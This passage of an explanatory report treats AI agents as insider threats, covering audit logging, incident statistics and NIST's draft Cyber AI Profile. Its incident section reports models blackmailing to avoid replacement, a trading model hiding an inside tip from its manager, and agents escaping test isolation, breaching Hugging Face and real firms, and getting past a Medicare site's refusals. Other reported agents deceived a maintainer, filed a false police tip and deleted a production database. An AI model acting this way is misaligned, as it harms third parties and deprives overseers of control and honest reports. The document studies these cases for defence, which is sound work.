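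Suppose the log shows a change to the valve maker's bank number at 10:04, made from the clerk's account. The agent uses the same account, so an investigator can't tell from the log whether the clerk or the agent made the change. If the agent had its own account, the investigator would at least know that. As it is, the clerk could lose her job over something the agent did, or she could blame the agent for a change she made herself.

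DTEX says that agents typically run under the user's account, but that records of which program started which often reveal the agent. A company has those records only if it collects them from employees' computers. Even then, they may show that the agent acted but not why. CyberScoop points out that if an organisation doesn't log prompts, it may never find out whether an agent misbehaved on its own or followed somebody's malicious instructions.

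In a survey by the security vendor Trellix, 79% of security chiefs said that AI makes insider incidents slower and more complicated to investigate, according to Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026). These are opinions, and Trellix has a commercial interest in the subject, but they are consistent with what the logs contain.

A log can identify the right person without showing the cause of an incident. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* describes an incident at Meta in which someone asked a technical question on an internal forum. A colleague had an AI agent analyse the question, and the agent posted a reply without permission. An employee followed its advice and exposed large amounts of company data to unauthorised engineers for more than two hours. Meta said that no user data was mishandled. The employee made a mistake but hardly misused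 anything. A log of the change would identify the employee but omit the agent's advice.

The CSF sets the right outcomes but does not specify how to achieve them. RS.AN-03 covers establishing what happened in an incident and finding its root cause, and PR.PS-04 covers generating logs and making them available for monitoring. SP 800-53 has a more specific control on the content of audit records (AU-3), which requires the type of event, its time, place, source and outcome, and the identity of any people or other entities involved. A careful reader would count the agent among those entities, but a company could log only the clerk's name, as it always has, and quite possibly pass an audit.

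### What the log must record

Suppose the clerk's assistant works under her login, and she tells it to use her own bank account. A useful record would contain something like this:

| What to record | Entry in the payment example | What it helps establish |
|---|---|---|
| Account | The clerk's login | Whose permissions the system accepted |
| Actor | Desktop assistant, session 4417 | Whether a person or an agent made the change |
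| Instruction | "Change the valve maker's account to the one ending 3306," typed in the clerk's session at 10:02 | Whether a person asked for the change |
| Material read | The supplier's record, with no emails or invoices | Whether a planted instruction could have reached the agent |
| Action | Account ending 8150 replaced with 3306 at 10:04 | What the agent did |
| Approval | None for the new number; a colleague released the payment at 16:30 | Who had a chance to stop it |

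These entries point to the clerk. If the only instruction were the month-end order to clear every invoice, and the material included an invoice with hidden text, they would point to a criminal outside the company. With the same instruction but no hidden text in that invoice, the most likely explanation would be that the AI acted without being instructed to.

The information needed to investigate misuse is usually spread across several systems. The accounting system has the account and the change, the AI agent's software has the instruction, and the mail server has the invoice. All of them need to store the same session number, or an investigator has to match the entries by time. The company should also keep copies of what the agent read, because a link to an email is useless once someone has deleted the email. Neither the employee nor the agent should be able to edit the logs.

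Giving the agent its own account lets the log separate its actions from the employee's, but the company still has to record who asked the agent to act. The agent's own explanation is poor evidence of who asked. The stock-trading model that Martin and Mercer describe left an inside tip out of its report to its manager.

Even a full record shows only that someone typed an instruction in the clerk's session, and a colleague could have used her unlocked computer. Prompts can also contain private matters, such as a question about an illness. In the Trellix survey, 46% of respondents named privacy, legal and compliance limits on monitoring as a barrier to detecting insider incidents, more than named any other barrier. A company could store prompts but let investigators open them only for a specific incident, with a second person's approval.

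### How often it happens and what it costs

None of the main studies measures employees' misuse of AI separately, and security vendors paid for or published all of them. The closest are Verizon's report, the Trellix survey, Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026) and IBM's annual study of data breaches, which Ponemon also conducts. VentureBeat (2025) reported IBM's figures for 2025, and Cybersecurity Dive reported those for 2026.

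| Study | Sponsor or publisher | Sample and method | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon, 2026 | Verizon | More than 22,000 confirmed breaches, from almost 100 data contributors | Insiders' deliberate misuse of access accounts for just under 4% of breaches |
| Ponemon Institute, 2026 | DTEX | Interviews with 8,750 IT and security staff at 354 organisations that had a material insider incident | Careless staff cause 53% of incidents, malicious insiders 27% and stolen credentials 20% |
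| IBM, 2025 (VentureBeat) | IBM | 3,470 interviews at 600 breached organisations | Breaches involving shadow AI cost $4.63 million on average, against $4.44 million for all breaches |
| IBM, 2026 (Cybersecurity Dive) | IBM | 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026 | 43% of security incidents involve shadow AI, more than double the year before |
| Trellix, 2026 (Help Net Security) | Trellix | Survey of 600 security chiefs at companies with more than 1,000 employees | Careless staff account for 43% of insider incidents, deliberate abuse for 29%, and AI or autonomous systems for 28% |

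IBM's 43% and Verizon's 4% measure different things. IBM counts incidents that involve shadow AI, though it may not have caused them, and studies only organisations that had a breach. Verizon's figure covers all deliberate misuse of access, with or without AI, and excludes breaches caused by simple mistakes.

Breaches involving shadow AI cost an average of $4.63 million, only about 4% more than the $4.44 million average for all breaches. VentureBeat put the difference at nearly 16%. IBM's *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025) is widely cited for finding that 97% of organisations with an AI-related security incident lacked proper AI access controls. Only 13% of the sample reported such an incident, so the 97% figure is based on fewer than 80 organisations.

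Ponemon puts the average cost of insider incidents of all kinds at $19.5 million a year per organisation. It estimates that each malicious incident costs about $742,000, whereas Carrier Management cites a 2025 IBM figure of $4.92 million. The gap probably arises because IBM studies data breaches, while Ponemon includes lesser damage to data, networks and systems. Neither figure shows how much of the cost comes from AI. Ponemon asked its sponsor, DTEX, to examine whether growing negligence is linked to shadow AI. DTEX has a commercial interest in finding a link because it sells a remedy for the problem.

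Ponemon's figures offer some support for existing defences. Tools that control powerful accounts save organisations an average of $6.1 million, and software that looks for unusual user behaviour saves $5.1 million. Organisations that buy such tools may be better run in other ways, so the tools may not account for all of the savings.

The Trellix survey comes closest to counting AI separately, but its categories overlap. Help Net Security notes that an agent acts for a person and uses that person's permissions. If the clerk's AI assistant sends $40,000 to the wrong account, her employer could record the loss as carelessness, deliberate abuse or an AI incident. If the employer's log contains only her name, it would have to guess which category applies.

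## What have AI agents done without being told to?

The best-documented cases come from AI laboratories, because they keep test records that can show when an agent acted without instruction, and several began publishing their findings in 2026. Testers there often switch off safeguards to see what a model can do. Agents doing ordinary office work have also caused damage in simpler ways, such as deleting a database.

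### The blackmail study

The comparison between AI agents and insiders draws heavily on a 2025 study by the AI developer Anthropic, *Agentic Misalignment: How LLMs could be insider threats*. The study followed a test of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4. Testers gave the model access to emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The model often tried to blackmail the engineer by threatening to reveal the affair, according to Anthropic's documentation, quoted in a blog post by Willison also titled *Agentic Misalignment*.

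Anthropic then tested 16 models in simulated companies and found that the problem was not unique to its own models. TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) reports that, under enough pressure, leading models took harmful actions to reach their goals or to keep themselves running. In another scenario, the harmful option was to leak confidential files to a competitor.

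Anyone who runs an insider threat programme would recognise the blackmail scenario. An employee learns that she is about to lose her job and has access to damaging information about the person responsible. However, companies routinely replace software without treating the upgrade as a dismissal.

The testers contrived the set-up by putting the affair and the planned replacement in the same set of emails, which made a threat an easy next step for a model that works by continuing text. In a real mailbox, those two facts, if present at all, would sit among thousands of messages about other things. O'Reilly's *Whistle-Blowing Models*, a comment written soon after the first results, noted that the blackmail seemed to have occurred only in research. It added that people usually attributed such behaviour to subtle conflicts among a model's instructions.

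This objection weakens the study as a forecast. Every run starts from the same carefully arranged emails, so the rate at which a model blackmails the engineer is a poor guide to what happens in a real office. But a stress test is meant to find out whether a failure can occur at all, and Anthropic showed that this one could, in models from more than one developer.

Later models seem to do better on the same scenarios. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a paper on prompting models to reason through ethical problems, repeated the blackmail and espionage scenarios. Every model clearly refused to leak the files, with or without the paper's prompting method. In the blackmail scenario, many responses using the method hit a length limit while the model was still deliberating. The researchers interpreted these as refusals in progress.

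Developers may have fixed the behaviour in general, or only in these scenarios, which had been public for a year and which any developer could train against. A pass therefore gives a company little assurance about how a model will behave in other situations. The researchers call for harder and less public scenarios.

### Unsanctioned actions in UK government tests

In July 2026, agents in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did harmful things to real people without being told to. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Each agent's task was to solve a security challenge on the range, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

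Two models account for all of it. Subtraction from AISI's figures gives the figures for the other models and the number of Mythos 5 runs with unsanctioned actions.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a publicly used open-source project. It posed as several invented people to press the maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. Agents also sent messages and files to real people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. One agent posted public notes offering to work with other agents on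 the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind.

Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* (2026) reports that AISI considered one incident the clearest example it had seen of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instructions to deceive. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. It attributed this partly to luck and vigilance, because in several cases a careful person, rather than a technical barrier, prevented harm.

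AISI's choices made the behaviour possible. It gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous activity. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to conclude that it had to go beyond the task to solve the challenge. But some agents behaved the same way even when they had all the instructions they needed.

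The ten runs out of 122 are not a failure rate for AI products, as Eurasia Review also points out. Nobody can buy these models in the configurations that AISI tested. The ten runs were also not independent, since later agents picked up what an earlier one had left, and most of the 19 actions belonged to a single line of activity. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or how far the agents were treating real people as characters in an exercise.

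The runs are still relevant to a manufacturer with an invoice agent. AISI attributes the behaviour mainly to persistence. Given a difficult goal, the agent kept looking for ways to reach it, and some of the ways it found involved deceiving people. An invoice agent with a month-end deadline and an invoice that fails its check is in a similar but milder situation. It has no hacking challenge to solve and probably no open internet access, so it has far fewer bad options, but it has permission to edit supplier records.

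### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

AISI's agents failed in their most serious attempts, but agents that OpenAI was testing had succeeded two weeks earlier. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses, and it had meant to isolate the test environment from the internet. On 8 July 2026, some of the agents reached the internet anyway and looked on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets, for material that would help them with their test.

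Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents ran their own code on 41 of the machines that serve datasets, obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards, did the rest. In a blog post based on Hugging Face's account, Dubach counts 17,613 actions by adding up the daily totals.

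Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July without knowing who they were. By the time it published a notice on 16 July, it had reported the break-in to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* (2026). On 17 July OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. On 20 July OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and the two companies realized they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

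Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the company found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. A non-profit group has sued OpenAI over the incident, and OpenAI says the suit is without merit.

The agents attacked Hugging Face from outside, but for OpenAI they were closer to insiders, because OpenAI had given them shared credentials for an internal server so that they could download software packages. The agents used those credentials to leave each other messages on the server, and later took administrator control of it. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. OpenAI found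 no effect on customer data.

It also had warnings. By late May, an internal team had seen an agent taking part in the message exchange and agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to the evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents' activity knocked the server out, responders discovered that someone had gained administrator control. The responders took the server offline and tightened access. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

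Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI largely agrees, writing that in hindsight some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. So its monitoring detected the agents two weeks before the break-in, but nobody both understood the alerts and had the authority to keep the evaluation switched off.

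### Three organisations breached in Anthropic's evaluations

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations. The earliest incidents happened in April.

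The exercises were capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into another machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the model in the prompt that the environment was a simulation without internet access. But Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other and left the connection open.

A different model was involved in each incident:

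- Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real company's website. In four runs it broke into the real company. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.
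- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. When it found evidence that the target was real and had nothing to do with the exercise, it stopped.

Whether these actions were uninstructed is debatable. Anthropic had told Claude to break into something and had set no limits on where to look. Anthropic argues that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the model, and that Claude may have had good reason to think real companies were part of the simulation. The US agencies' definition of a control incident includes an operator's implicit limits, and a prompt describing a simulation surely implies that real companies are off limits. On that reading, the actions were uninstructed, though the operator's mistake caused them.

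Anthropic's argument explains some runs better than others. In all four Opus 4.7 runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the target was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Mythos 5 wrote early in its reasoning that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then concluded from weak evidence that it was still in a simulation. Anthropic concedes that the lengths Claude went to were less than ideal, whatever it believed. The company has an interest in blaming the set-up, and it has been arranging an independent review with METR, which evaluates AI models.

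Anthropic is also somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three models was the one that stopped, although it warns against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases. The AISI runs give another reason for caution, because Mythos 5 is newer than Opus 4.7 and accounted for 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions in those runs.

Anthropic's rate, about one run in 23,500, is far lower than AISI's one in 12, mostly because they counted different events in different tests. Anthropic counted only successful break-ins, across many kinds of test, while AISI also counted failed attempts, on a single hard challenge with the internet deliberately open.

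### Research tasks that ended in a breach and a false police tip

An AI agent can hack a system while doing a task unrelated to hacking. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines online as part of an internal evaluation. It tried to get data from the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's health insurance scheme. When the site refused some of its requests, the agent got around the refusals and opened files that were not public.

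OpenAI later told the agency by email that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* (2026) reports that the agent also saw aggregate statistics that were not public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* (2026), Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor, but elsewhere called the incident utterly unacceptable.

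Accounts differ on what else the agent did that day. The deputy prime minister said its contacts with three other agencies' websites appeared entirely normal. But according to a later timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents tabled in parliament, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one of those agencies, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, before it reached the Medicare site.

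Services Australia did not notice the hack, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would look into why. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of past agent activity that it began after the Hugging Face attack. It took four more weeks to tell anyone outside the company, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts".

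The warning also travelled slowly after that. On 10 September OpenAI emailed a mailbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff checked it once a day and opened the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the site offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September, nine days after the email. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* (2026) points out that on 16 September OpenAI published six reports of misbehaving models without mentioning this one. OpenAI's disclosure rules put cases that affect third parties on what it calls a slow track.

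The Medicare incident is a stronger case of uninstructed action than Anthropic's three incidents because nobody had asked the agent to attack anything or told it that the internet was simulated. It had a routine question to answer, and the site's refusals showed which data were off limits.

A smaller incident a month later shows how a list of prohibitions can leave a gap. An Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. On 18 July, it filled in the form on a Philadelphia police page appealing for information about unsolved murders, reporting a made-up sighting of somebody who matched the description. Anthropic's instructions had ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they hadn't ruled out filling in forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic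 AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

The police system marked the tip as spam, and it never reached a detective. Anthropic found out on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The model seems to have gone beyond its instructions, even though no rule forbade using the form, because an instruction to try out web pages doesn't include lying to the police.

### Damage in ordinary business use

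The PocketOS deletion is the best-known case from a company using an agent for ordinary work. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, had Cursor, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, do a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of a system that developers use for testing. The agent ran into mismatched credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume that it thought only the staging environment used. The live system used the same volume, and the production database and its backups were gone nine seconds later.

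Crane described this in a post on 25 April 2026 that LatestLY's *AI Goes Rogue!* (2026) quotes at length. He wrote that it had happened the day before, on 24 April, although IT Brew places it in May. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage. PocketOS helped its customers, car rental businesses, rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

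Like the invoice agent with the valve maker's record, the PocketOS agent met an obstacle in the middle of a task and removed it when it should have asked. It didn't deceive anybody, and it didn't need to hack anything because its access already allowed the deletion. Crane blames both the agent and the cloud provider, Railway, whose system carried out a permanent deletion without asking for confirmation.

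When Crane asked the agent what had happened, it wrote a vivid confession listing the rules it had broken. People have quoted it widely, but an agent's account of itself is weaker evidence than the logs. The sequence of commands shows that the agent did delete the volume without asking, as it confessed. It is harder to establish whether the agent "guessed", as it also wrote.

Other business cases are weaker evidence. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* (2026) describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly wiped a finished season. The Meta agent that posted its advice without permission is another case, but data was exposed only after an employee followed the advice. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, 65% of enterprises reported at least one harmful incident related to an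 agent, according to IT Brew. That figure isn't limited to uninstructed actions, and would presumably include an agent that leaked data because an employee told it to or because a criminal had hijacked it.

The evidence from business use is a few stories and a broad survey. Laboratory evidence is detailed but comes from unusual conditions. Nobody has published how often agents doing ordinary office work act without instructions. The business cases suggest that the damage depends heavily on what the agent's account allows it to do, and rather little on how cunning the model is.

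### Which function failed first, and how long it took to notice

The table lists the six best-documented incidents in date order. Detection means when the agent's operator became aware of the incident, and notice is counted from then. None of the operators sorted its failures by CSF function, so the CSF function column is a judgement based on their accounts.

| Date (2026) | Operator | Affected party | Kind of case | CSF function that failed first | Time to detection | Time from detection to notice |
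|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From April | Anthropic, with Irregular | Three unnamed organisations | Laboratory hacking evaluation; debatable whether uninstructed | Govern: misunderstanding with a partner about internet access | Up to about 3 months | 3 days; one organisation still not reached on 30 July |
| 24 April | PocketOS | PocketOS and its customers | Business use; uninstructed | Protect: the agent's access allowed permanent deletion | Within a day | Public post the next day |
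| 18 June | OpenAI | Services Australia | Laboratory research evaluation; uninstructed | Protect: nothing confined the agent to public data | Up to 55 days | 29 days |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI | Hugging Face | Laboratory hacking evaluation; uninstructed | Protect: the isolation failed | 8 days to an alert, 9 to the link with Hugging Face | Same day |
| 18 July | Anthropic | Philadelphia police | Laboratory web task; debatable whether uninstructed | Protect: nothing blocked the form | 72 days | 9 days |
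| 25–28 July | AISI | An open-source maintainer and other GitHub users | Laboratory hacking evaluation; uninstructed | Identify: no fresh look at the risk of open internet access | Up to 3 days | Within about a week |

Some of these entries could reasonably be different. AISI says it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough, so Identify is the natural choice, but the open connection could also be classed as a failure of Protect. For Hugging Face, the detection time depends on how it is measured. OpenAI needed eight days from the break-in, but going by its alert of 27 June, it had detected the agents before the break-in.

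Anthropic's three breaches and the Medicare case went unnoticed for a long time because the operators found them only when they went back through old records, which both companies did after the Hugging Face attack. Without that attack, Services Australia might still not know about the Medicare case. AISI had an alert and staff who began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and it contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it.

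The targets did somewhat better than the delays suggest. Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own. The software registry's security systems removed Claude's malicious package, a maintainer rejected the malicious code, and a spam filter stopped the false tip. These are ordinary defences that don't rely on AI, and they worked on agents much as they work on people. But Services Australia did not detect the breach, and neither did the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach.

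The chief operating officer of Mitiga, which sells security services, counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. About half reached an outside party, he writes in TechRadar. He estimates that the true number is probably over 80 but doesn't explain how he arrived at that figure. He also says Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May.

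Almost all of these accounts come from laboratories, but that doesn't show that agents behave better in ordinary business uses such as accounts payable. The large laboratories can search billions of recorded runs, and since July they have been under pressure to publish what they find. A manufacturer whose agent changes a supplier's record without reporting it has no such archive and no reason to announce the loss. The PocketOS case is public because the company's founder chose to write about it.

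## How are NIST and other agencies adapting the framework to AI agents?

NIST published its first draft of advice on using the CSF with AI in December 2025, four months before the earliest of those six incidents. The draft leaves the framework's 106 subcategories unchanged and adds notes on how to achieve them when AI is involved. NIST has since been working out how much more to write about agents. Meanwhile, other agencies have published guidance that deals more directly with agents acting on their own.

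### The draft Cyber AI Profile

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025, NIST IR 8596) proposes a Community Profile for AI. NIST calls it an initial preliminary draft and warns that it may change significantly.

The draft profile is for any organisation that builds AI, uses it or might face an attacker who uses it. NIST chose not to define AI, and its examples range from language models to search engines and scheduling software. The same profile therefore covers an agent that handles invoices and a program that forecasts demand for a restaurant.

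NIST divides the subject into three focus areas:

- Secure is about protecting the organisation's own AI systems, including their data and suppliers.
- Defend is about using AI for security work, such as sorting through thousands of alerts.
- Thwart is about preparing for attackers who use AI, for example to write convincing phishing emails.

NIST gives each subcategory a priority from 1 to 3 in each focus area. Level 1 is high priority, for outcomes that an organisation should normally address first. Level 2 is moderate priority and comes next. Level 3 is "foundational", for outcomes that matter but are less urgent. NIST stresses that foundational doesn't mean low priority, and that the numbers don't reflect how hard an outcome is to achieve. It also says that the ranking is subjective, since it rests on expert judgement and observations in the field. Each rank comes with a short list of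 things to consider. Where NIST found nothing specific to AI, it wrote that standard cybersecurity practices apply.

The accounts payable agent belongs mainly under Secure. So does the invoice with hidden text, because NIST includes protection from adversarial inputs in that area. The dishonest clerk is harder to place, because Thwart covers adversaries who use AI, but NIST's examples are phishing, malware and automated break-ins, not an employee using the company's own agent. When an agent acts without instruction, there is no adversary, so Secure is the only area that fits. NIST notes under Secure that AI behaviour tends to be harder to predict than that of other computer systems.

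### Insiders and agents in the draft

The word "insider" appears in a list of ways AI can help defenders, which includes spotting insider threats through unusual behaviour. The entries for the 106 subcategories don't use the word.

One entry connects agents with insiders, apparently by accident. Under ID.RA-03, on identifying internal and external threats, NIST advises organisations to consider the uncertainties of autonomous behaviour alongside other threats, because some AI systems can run arbitrary code. The same entry refers to PM-12, the SP 800-53 control for an insider threat programme. NIST copied that reference from its existing mapping between the Cybersecurity Framework and SP 800-53. NIST doesn't suggest that agents belong in the insider threat programme, though a careful reader could conclude this from the entry.

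The table gives the draft's rankings for the outcomes that matter most for insiders and agents.

| Subcategory | Secure | Defend | Thwart | Main advice on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GV.RR-02, roles and responsibilities | 3 | 1 | 2 | Make a person responsible for what an AI system does |
| GV.RR-04, human resources practices | 1 | 3 | 1 | Define the roles and skills of staff who manage AI, and use them in hiring and training |
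| ID.RA-03, internal and external threats | 1 | 1 | 1 | Consider autonomous behaviour alongside other threats |
| PR.AA-01, identities and credentials | 1 | 2 | 1 | Give each AI system a unique, traceable identity |
| PR.AA-05, access permissions | 1 | 2 | 1 | Give AI systems their own permissions, and apply least privilege |
| DE.CM-03, monitoring of personnel | 2 | 3 | 2 | Monitor how staff use AI tools, including outside ones |
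| DE.CM-09, monitoring of software | 1 | 1 | 2 | Monitor AI systems for unusual activity and track their actions |
| RS.MI-01, containing incidents | 2 | 3 | 2 | Contain incidents quickly, since AI can act faster than people |

PR.AA-01 and PR.AA-05 are the most useful of these for a company with an agent, and NIST ranks both as high priority under Secure. A manufacturer that followed them would give the accounts payable agent its own account and would have to ask whether the agent needs to edit supplier records.

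The two personnel outcomes still concern people. GV.RR-04 ranks high under Secure because staff need to understand an AI model's limitations and know what to do when it makes a mistake. DE.CM-03 covers cases such as an employee pasting a contract into a chatbot. For agents, NIST relies on DE.CM-09, which it ranks higher.

That division makes sense only when a person and an agent act separately. If the clerk tells the agent to change a bank number, one outcome covers monitoring her and another covers monitoring the agent, but someone still has to match the two sets of records. DE.AE-03, the outcome on correlating information from several sources, covers that step. NIST ranks it 3 under Secure and notes that standard practices apply.

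NIST also notes that an agent may have access to data or tools that its user wouldn't normally have, which is how the clerk gets around her own permissions. Under PR.AA-02, it advises using cryptographic signatures to tie the agent's identity to its credentials. The signatures prove which agent made a request, but they don't stop the clerk from using the agent's permissions, because the request does come from the agent.

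GV.RR-02, which covers deciding who is responsible for an AI system, is a high priority under Defend, where the system might block network traffic, but only foundational under Secure, where it might pay suppliers. This ranking is odd, because the decision seems at least as urgent when the system can make payments.

Much of the draft's most specific advice on agents is also in the Defend column. NIST recommends taking the same precautions with each agent as with a privileged user, reviewing its permissions periodically, and requiring human approval or a policy check before it changes a network. If an attacker compromises an agent, the organisation should quickly remove the agent's autonomy or privileges. This advice would also suit a finance agent, but NIST wrote it for the security team's own AI. A manufacturer that read only the Secure column for PR.AA-03 (authentication) and RS.MI-01 would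 learn that standard practices apply.

Two other entries are relevant to agents that leave their intended environment. Under PR.PS-05, Megas and colleagues advise that most organisations should restrict arbitrary code execution by agents, confine it to an isolated environment, require approval for it or forbid it altogether. Under PR.IR-01, they warn that agents may try to reach networks in ways that neither people nor conventional bots do. Both outcomes rank 2 under Secure. That looks too low for a laboratory testing agents that can hack, as OpenAI was when its agents reached Hugging Face, but it is probably about right for the typical organisation in the draft's very broad audience.

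### The choice over agents in May 2026

The comment period for NIST's Cyber AI Profile ran from 16 December 2025 to 30 January 2026 and drew more than 1,400 comments. NIST also held a workshop in January. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants called for consistent terms, use cases that would make the profile easier to apply, and a profile that stays stable over time.

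Many of the comments were about agents, and NIST accepted that the draft needed more on them. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for an online working session on 5 May, describes three ways to add this material. NIST could write a separate section on agents, add agent examples for every focus area, or add examples only to the subcategories where agents make the most difference. NIST prefers the third option.

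NIST favors adding material on agents to selected subcategories, mainly because readers liked the existing structure and these additions would barely change it. Agents don't affect every outcome equally, so NIST could write a good deal about access control, for example, and little or nothing about protecting equipment from floods. It also wants the profile to remain technology-neutral, singling out one type of AI only where that helps. It thinks that agent examples throughout would give agents too much weight compared with other AI, and that a separate section would be hard to apply and to keep consistent with the rest of the document.

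There is still a decent case for a separate section. NIST concedes that such a section would acknowledge the growing importance of agents and provide space to cover problems such as goal hijacking, in which someone redirects an agent toward a different goal. Agent failures also tend to involve several functions at once. To prevent the $40,000 loss, the manufacturer might need to restrict editing of supplier records, name an owner for the agent and keep copies of what it reads. Someone working through the profile one subcategory at a time could easily do the first and miss the other two.

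The argument for covering agents in every entry is that the December draft has gaps. If NIST had to consider agents each time, it would presumably notice that its advice on privileged users belongs under Secure as well as Defend. But there are 318 entries, one for each of 106 subcategories in each of three focus areas, and many of the additions would repeat one another.

Adding material to selected subcategories seems reasonable for a document with such a wide audience. NIST could also include a short overview of agents that points to those subcategories, which would address much of the argument for a separate section. Choosing the subcategories is harder. One of NIST's criteria is whether a topic applies to most uses of agents or mainly to high-risk ones. Uninstructed action might not meet this criterion, since most documented cases come from laboratories. The PocketOS deletion is a reason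 to include it anyway, because that agent was doing routine work.

NIST also listed topics that it might add under each function. They are examples for discussion, but they deal with the invoice agent much better than the December draft does:

- To limit what a dishonest clerk could do through the agent, Govern could include transaction limits and extra approval for sensitive operations.
- Against hidden text in an invoice, Protect could include treating all outside content as untrusted and running strict checks before the agent takes a sensitive action.
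- For an agent that edits the record on its own, Detect could include watching for unusual sequences of actions, and Respond could include a plan for "unintended autonomous actions".

The list of things to log includes prompts, the content an agent retrieves, its actions, the approvals it receives, and the identities of the user and the agent. With those records, an investigator could fill in every row of the log for the clerk's bank-number change. NIST also proposes linking an agent's actions to the requests behind them, so the investigator wouldn't have to match entries by time.

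NIST favours the same selective approach for zero trust, which commenters also wanted covered in more detail. The additions would cover practices such as just-in-time access, which grants a permission only when a task needs it. The accounts payable agent could then edit a supplier's record only while handling an approved change of bank.

The profile is not yet final. Comments on the preliminary draft are supposed to shape the next version, the initial public draft. NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments" on 14 November 2026, more than nine months after the comment period closed. The page has adopted the government's new term and now calls the Cyber AI Profile the Cyber SI Profile, but the draft keeps its old title, so searching for both names will help anyone looking for the next version.

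### Control overlays, agent identity and a question about misaligned models

Like the CSF itself, even a finished profile would not specify which controls to use. NIST is therefore writing a companion series called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems. An overlay adapts controls from the SP 800-53 catalogue to a particular situation. Megas and colleagues list the planned use cases as generative AI, predictive AI and agentic AI, which includes both single agents and groups of agents that work together.

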